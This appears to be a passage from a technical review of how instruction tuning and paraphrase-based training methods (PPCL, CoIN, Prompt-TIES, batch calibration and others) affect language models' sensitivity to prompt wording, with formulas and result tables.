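A fair comparison of all three kinds of model would require giving the same prompts to a base model, an instruction-tuned version of it, and a version trained further on one task. The closest studies each omit part of this comparison.

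Chatterjee and colleagues compared base, FLAN-only and chat models. Neither they nor Qin and colleagues included a model trained on a single task. Sadrieh trained base models, but on many tasks at once.

Fierro and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and ten instruction-tuned versions of it on the same four tasks. Afterwards, the instruction-tuned versions were usually more consistent than LLaMA-7B, which suggests that earlier instruction tuning can still make a difference after task fine-tuning. But they reworded the inputs instead of the instruction, and the comparison doesn't show how consistent each model was before it trained on the task.

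These studies used different models, prompts and measures, so joining them together can't fill the gaps. For example, the sensitivity of Choi's smallest model fell from 0.0905 to 0.0265 after task fine-tuning with the short training instruction. If the base version's sensitivity was 0.03, then instruction tuning tripled it and task fine-tuning only reversed the increase, whereas if it was 0.20, both stages lowered it.

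Choi's method could distinguish these cases with little change. It compares the probabilities of two labels, so it would work even with a base model that rarely answers with a label.

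## Can training on paraphrases remove the sensitivity?

Training on paraphrases reduces prompt sensitivity but hasn't removed it. In 2026, Sadrieh compared seven ways of training on paraphrases against ordinary training on one template per dataset. Across all eight methods, the gap between the best and worst templates averaged 34% to 57% of the average score, depending on the model. Objectives designed to make a model treat paraphrases alike usually did no better than mixing several phrasings into the training data.

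### Several phrasings of each example

The simplest method changes the data and keeps the ordinary loss. Each training example $j$ appears under several templates $l$, and the loss for a batch $B$ (the set of prompts that the model processes together) is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(j,l)\in B} \text{CE}(j,l),$$

where $\text{CE}(j,l)$ is the cross-entropy, the usual instruction-tuning loss on the response.

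In 2025, Chenxing Wei and colleagues published PAFT (prompt-agnostic fine-tuning), which trains a model on paraphrases of a task's prompt. A commercial language model writes the paraphrases, and training uses one for a fixed number of steps before moving to the next. PAFT beat training on a single prompt, but Sadrieh points out that the PAFT team tried only this schedule. The alternatives are to shuffle all the templates together or to put every phrasing of an example into the same batch.

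### Penalising changes in the output

In 2023, Sun and colleagues proposed a remedy for the gap they had found between seen and unseen instructions. They gave a model the same input with a reference instruction and with a paraphrase by GPT-4, then penalised the difference between the resulting probabilities for each response token $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{paraphrase}}^{(t)},\, p_{\text{reference}}^{(t)}\big).$$

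They added this term to the usual loss with a weight of 0.8. Training adjusted only a soft prompt, a set of artificial tokens in front of the instruction, and left the model's weights unchanged. The table shows average accuracy in percent with seen and unseen instructions.

| Model and test | Before, seen | Before, unseen | After, seen | After, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B, MMLU | 48.1 | 47.5 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
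| Flan-T5-3B, BIG-bench Lite | 56.1 | 51.9 | 55.9 | 53.7 |
| Alpaca-7B, MMLU | 41.9 | 39.7 | 42.4 | 41.8 |
| Alpaca-7B, BIG-bench Lite | 47.6 | 42.9 | 47.9 | 46.6 |

The gap shrank by about half or more in all four rows. The penalty seems to account for most of the reduction, since training the soft prompt on the same paraphrases without it had hardly any effect. Updating all the model's weights hurt performance even with the penalty, and Flan-T5-3B's accuracy on unseen MMLU instructions fell from 47.5% to 43.6%.

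These are average accuracies, so they don't show whether the model's scores varied less across unseen instructions. A soft prompt that raised accuracy by the same amount on every unseen instruction would produce the same table.

PPCL (prompt perturbation consistency learning), which Qiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on an original prompt and a reworded one together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\,\text{CE}_{\text{original}} + \lambda_2\,\text{CE}_{\text{reworded}} + \lambda_3\,\text{JS}(\bar p,\bar q).$$

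Here $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are the model's token probabilities under the two prompts, averaged over all the positions in the correct response. The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q).$$

The divergence is symmetric in the two prompts and can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose the response is one token long and the model divides its probability between "yes" and "no". If "yes" gets 0.9 under one prompt and 0.6 under the other, the divergence is 0.063. If "yes" gets 0.1 under both, the divergence is zero even if "yes" is correct, so only the two cross-entropy terms reward correct answers.

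### Pulling hidden states together

*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoIN, a method that works on hidden states instead of outputs. CoIN compares each training example with a positive partner, which has the same input and response but a reworded instruction, and with negative partners, which have the same instruction but a different input and response.

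If $h$ is the hidden state of the original example, $h^+$ that of its positive partner and $h_i^-$ those of its negative partners, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} = -\ln \frac{e^{\cos(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(h,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{\cos(h,h_i^-)/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau = 0.05$, small differences in similarity change the loss a lot. If the positive partner has a cosine similarity of 0.9 and a single negative partner has 0.8, the loss is 0.13. If both have 0.9, the loss is 0.69.

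Yan and colleagues add this to the cross-entropy and scale it so that the two terms are about equal in size, with an upper limit of 1,000 on the scaling factor. (The paper's formula takes the maximum of that limit and the ratio of the two losses, but an upper limit would require the minimum.)

Researchers used CoIN to train Alpaca on 52,000 entries from 25 FLAN datasets, then tested it on ten datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The test used new instructions for tasks the model had seen in training. Some instructions were clean, and others had misspellings, substituted words, random strings at the end or a different style of phrasing. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, CoIN raised accuracy by an average of 2.5% and lowered the standard deviation across instructions for every kind of change.

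### When phrasings pull in different directions

Sadrieh studied training steps in which several phrasings of an example share a batch. Each phrasing has its own gradient, a list of numbers that gives how strongly and in which direction it pushes each of the model's parameters. Ordinary training averages these gradients. The table shows an invented example with two phrasings and three parameters, along with the result of Prompt-TIES, one of Sadrieh's two methods for combining gradients.

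| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing A | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Phrasing B | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary average | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |

The phrasings agree about parameter 1 but have opposite signs on the other two, so the average hardly changes those. To measure how much this costs, Sadrieh compares the length of the average gradient $\bar g$ with the mean length of the $T$ separate gradients:

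$$\text{cancellation} = 1 - \frac{\lVert\bar g\rVert}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_l \lVert g_l\rVert}.$$

In the example, the lengths are 0.71 and 0.89, so cancellation removes 20%.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs on 57% of the trainable parameters, and averaging removed about a fifth of the gradient's length. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradients conflicted on 64% of the trainable parameters, and averaging removed 17.5% of the length. The conflicts were most common in the early layers. In the 8B model, they affected 81% of the attention parameters in the first layer and 57% in the last, which makes sense if the early layers deal more with the surface form of a prompt.

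The phrasings agreed much more than chance would predict, since five templates with completely random gradient signs would produce a conflict in 94% of parameters. The average gradient is also the gradient of the average loss, so if two phrasings need opposite changes to a parameter, a small step may be the right compromise. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether removing the conflicts helps.

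Prompt-TIES adapts TIES, a method for merging separately trained models. It has three steps:

1. Trim each phrasing's gradient by setting the smallest 20% of its entries to zero. In the example, dropping the smallest of the three entries leaves (0.8, 0.6, 0) for phrasing A and (0.6, −0.4, 0) for phrasing B.
2. Choose a sign for each parameter by adding up the remaining entries. For parameter 2, the sum is 0.2, so the sign is positive.
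3. Average only the entries with the chosen sign. Parameter 2 gets 0.6 from phrasing A, and the −0.4 from phrasing B no longer counts.

Prompt-DARE replaces the first step with randomly setting each entry to zero with a probability of 20%. It divides the remaining entries by 0.8, which keeps each entry's expected value the same. For example, an entry of 0.6 becomes either 0 or 0.75. Prompt-DARE then chooses signs and averages as Prompt-TIES does. Both methods have to store a separate gradient for every template, which takes much more memory than ordinary training.

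### Comparing the methods on four models

Sadrieh used the same four base models and 11 test datasets of unfamiliar task types as the study by Sadrieh and Štefánik. Training updated all the weights of the two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, but used LoRA for the two 8B models. All methods used the same training examples.

The main measure of sensitivity was the variance of an example's score across templates, averaged over the examples on which the model scored at least 0.375 with at least one template. If scores were always 0 or 1, a variance of 0.11 would mean that about one template in eight disagreed with the rest on each of these examples.

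In each cell below, the first number is the average Rouge-L score (higher is better) and the second is the variance (lower is steadier).

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.481, 0.149 | 0.521, 0.133 | 0.638, 0.036 | 0.585, 0.033 |
| Several, shuffled | 0.522, 0.114 | 0.548, 0.124 | 0.658, 0.031 | 0.599, 0.033 |
| Several, one per batch | 0.540, 0.115 | 0.539, 0.124 | 0.649, 0.029 | 0.580, 0.033 |
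| Several, all in one batch | 0.504, 0.119 | 0.547, 0.111 | 0.640, 0.034 | 0.561, 0.034 |
| PPCL | 0.521, 0.124 | 0.511, 0.143 | 0.655, 0.022 | 0.569, 0.036 |
| CoIN | 0.510, 0.119 | 0.545, 0.130 | 0.643, 0.035 | 0.594, 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.500, 0.067 | 0.541, 0.056 | 0.643, 0.026 | 0.550, 0.034 |
| Prompt-DARE | 0.481, 0.063 | 0.540, 0.056 | 0.637, 0.029 | 0.546, 0.033 |

Training on several templates shuffled together gave the highest average score in three of the four models. The number of templates mattered more than which ones they were. In Qwen3-0.6B, the score on the worst template rose from 0.379 after training on one template per dataset to 0.452 after training on all of them (an average of 6.3 per dataset). Picking the template that had seemed best for each dataset didn't work. The same model scored slightly higher after training on the one that had seemed worst (0.541 versus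 0.532).

In the small models, the two gradient-merging methods had by far the lowest variance, 41% to 55% lower than with shuffled templates. The average score fell by less than a point in Qwen3-0.6B, but in Llama-3.2-1B it fell by two points with Prompt-TIES and four with Prompt-DARE.

The size of this improvement depends heavily on the scoring. When variance is measured only on examples that the model got exactly right under at least one template, Prompt-TIES lowers it by 21% in Llama-3.2-1B and 40% in Qwen3-0.6B. Under forced choice, the reductions are 8% and 2%. So gradient merging seems to have made the models' written answers more consistent, but had much less effect on which answer they gave the highest probability. Sadrieh reasonably prefers Rouge-L because people use models to generate text, but a developer who scores the allowed answers directly would gain very little.

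Steadier answers aren't always better ones either. Sadrieh examined six questions from COPA, a test of cause and effect, on which Llama-3.2-1B had varied the most after training on shuffled templates. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under all seven templates on four of the six. Three of those answers were right. On the fourth, the model decided every time that a couple who got engaged would then take some time apart. (Almost any other model would look steadier on these questions, since Sadrieh picked them for their high variance.)

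Gradient merging also did little for the worst templates. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average score on each dataset's worst template was 0.304 with Prompt-TIES and 0.309 with shuffled templates. CoIN did best on this measure, with 0.384, although its variance was ordinary. Gradient merging seems to have reduced interactions between template and example, but not the effects of the templates themselves.

### Why the larger models gained less

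Neither gradient-merging method had a clear advantage in the 8B models. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA updates not sharing a common coordinate system, so comparing them parameter by parameter doesn't work. The explanation draws on earlier research into merging LoRA weights from separately trained models. It is less convincing here because the gradients from all the phrasings apply to the same LoRA weights at the same point in training.

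Size could also be the reason, since every large model used LoRA and no small model did. The 8B models had little variance left to remove. Sadrieh also didn't tune the learning rates for gradient merging, but used the median of the rates chosen for the other methods. Training a small model with LoRA would help separate these explanations and take little compute.

The results for Qwen3-8B were odd throughout. Training on several templates barely changed its variance. When it was trained on a single template, its average score was 0.585 with the first template in each dataset's list but 0.501 with the third. Sadrieh suspects the cause was that its output layer was not trained, whereas Llama-3.1-8B's was, and advises caution about the results. They do look unrepresentative, because in the later paper by Sadrieh and Štefánik, Qwen3-8B scored 0.634 after training on one template per dataset, higher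 than with any method in the thesis.

The two studies also differ on the best way to arrange the templates. The thesis recommends shuffling them, whereas Sadrieh and Štefánik found that using one template per batch gave the most reliable gains on the worst template. In their paper, one template per batch raised Qwen3-0.6B's worst score from 0.308 to 0.449, compared with 0.406 for shuffling. In the thesis, shuffling scored higher on the same measure, at 0.441 to 0.416. Differences of this size may depend on the details of a training run. The significance tests in both studies resample only the test examples, so they don't account for random variation between training runs.

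In both studies, putting every phrasing of an example into one batch was usually a poor choice. Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute this to conflicting gradients, but such a batch also contains fewer distinct examples, which could worsen results by itself.

They also tested whether training was necessary by giving the base models four worked examples in the prompt. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.660 this way, better than after training on one template per dataset and close to the best multi-template result of 0.673. Llama-3.2-1B did much worse with the examples (0.192) than after single-template training (0.479).

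### Why PPCL and CoIN rarely helped

CoIN had the effect its loss was designed to produce, but in the wrong place. Sadrieh measured how much more similar the hidden states were for two phrasings of one example than for different examples. At the last token of the response, where CoIN applies its loss, this difference in cosine similarity was between 0.74 and 0.79 for CoIN and at most 0.06 for any other method. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to start answering, CoIN had almost no advantage in the Qwen models and did worse than some simpler methods in the Llama models.

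A likely reason is that the loss allows a shortcut. The positive partner always has the same response as the original example, while the negative partners never do. By the last token of the response, the model has already processed the answer, so it can separate the two groups by whether the answer was "yes" or "no", without recognising that two instructions mean the same thing.

Sadrieh then moved the loss to the last token of the prompt and retrained the two small models. The difference in similarity at that token rose to 0.61 in both, from 0.21 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.08 in Qwen3-0.6B. But neither model became steadier, and Qwen3-0.6B's average score fell by 4.4 points. In these two models, making the hidden states of paraphrases more alike wasn't enough to make the answers more consistent. This is some of the best evidence available on whether similar hidden states cause consistent answers,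 because the experiment changed the hidden states through training instead of comparing released models.

PPCL's effect didn't carry over to new tasks. On new examples of the training tasks, it gave the lowest divergence between templates in both Llama models. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the divergence at the start of the response was 0.024, compared with 0.032 for shuffled templates. On unfamiliar tasks, it was 0.088, slightly worse than the 0.084 for shuffling. Training on several templates had alone removed most of the divergence on familiar tasks, which left little for the penalty to remove.

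That may also explain why the penalty looked so much better in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. They compared it with brief training on a small set of paraphrases, whereas Sadrieh compared PPCL with a much stronger alternative, full training on several templates for nearly every dataset.

PPCL did work well in Llama-3.1-8B, where it had the lowest variance of any method and the best score on the worst templates. A developer couldn't have predicted this from the other three models, and in both Qwen models PPCL had a higher variance than training on a single template. Better tuning might make PPCL more reliable. Sadrieh tuned the weight of the penalty on only one model and took CoIN's settings from the original paper.

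All these results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and most come from questions with short answers. Sadrieh stopped after supervised training, so preference training might strengthen or undo any of the differences.

### Varied layouts on 52 tasks

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that don't change the model's weights. They tested eight small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each task had ten prompt formats that differed only in layout, such as capitals, separators and option labels. The baseline was a prompt with two worked examples in the same layout as the question.

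Compared with the baseline, fine-tuning with LoRA on varied layouts raised accuracy a lot but significantly reduced the spread in only one of eight models. The spread was larger in another and not clearly different in the other six. Adding a PPCL-style penalty lowered accuracy and widened the spread. When the fine-tuning data came from a general instruction dataset instead of the test tasks, accuracy fell below the baseline.

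This doesn't show that varied layouts are useless. The team didn't fine-tune a version on a single layout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of fine-tuning. The worked examples also helped the baseline with the layout, which may have made it hard to beat.

A much cheaper method, batch calibration, had a smaller spread than the baseline in six of the eight models. It averages the log-probability of each possible answer over a batch of questions, then subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability on each question:

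$$\text{score}(y \mid x) = \ln p(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y \mid x_i).$$

If a layout makes a model lean towards "yes" on every question, batch calibration removes the lean by subtraction. But it assumes that the correct answers are fairly evenly balanced. When the data was changed so that 90% of the questions in each task had the same correct answer, batch calibration lost more of its performance than any other method. It also can't correct a layout that suits some questions but not others, because it makes the same adjustment to all of them.

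Larger models varied less. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. Asking the same question in five layouts and taking the most common answer lowered the spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. This method works without access to the model's probabilities, but it costs five times as much to run.

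### When the wording should change the answer

All of these training methods encourage a model to give the same answer when the wording changes, which is a mistake if the meaning changes too. For example, one COPA template gives a statement followed by "because" or "so", then asks the model to choose between two continuations. After "I spent the day at the pool so", the right choice is "My face got sunburned", but that would make no sense after "because". A model that had learned to overlook small changes in a prompt might miss the difference.

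The penalties alone can't stop a model from learning to ignore instructions, because Sun and colleagues' KL term and PPCL's divergence are both zero for a model that ignores the instruction completely. The cross-entropy term discourages this only if the correct response depends on the instruction, and in many datasets the task is obvious from the input alone. Flan-T5-11B already barely reacted when Sun and colleagues added "not" to an instruction for identifying languages. They report results for the penalty only with correct instructions, so we can't tell whether it made this problem worse.

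Faulty paraphrases add to the risk. If a paraphrase adds a condition, penalizing different outputs for the two prompts trains the model to ignore that condition.

CoIN's negative partners always have the same instruction as the original example. Yan and colleagues chose them because models could already tell apart the instructions for different tasks, so contrasting those instructions taught the model little. CoIN therefore never trains the model to separate two instructions that look alike but mean different things.

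Sadrieh's comparison can't detect the problem either, because it excludes templates that change the task. Excluding them is reasonable, since they would distort a measure of sensitivity to equivalent prompts.

CoIN's formula would also work with harder negative partners. For example, if a prompt pairs a film review with the question "Is this review positive?", its positive partner could ask "Is the review a positive one?" and its negative partner "Is this review negative?" The input would be the same in all three prompts, so the model would have to use the instruction to tell them apart. This might also improve consistency, since T0's accuracy usually varied less across equivalent prompts after Sanh and colleagues added task-changing prompts to its training data.
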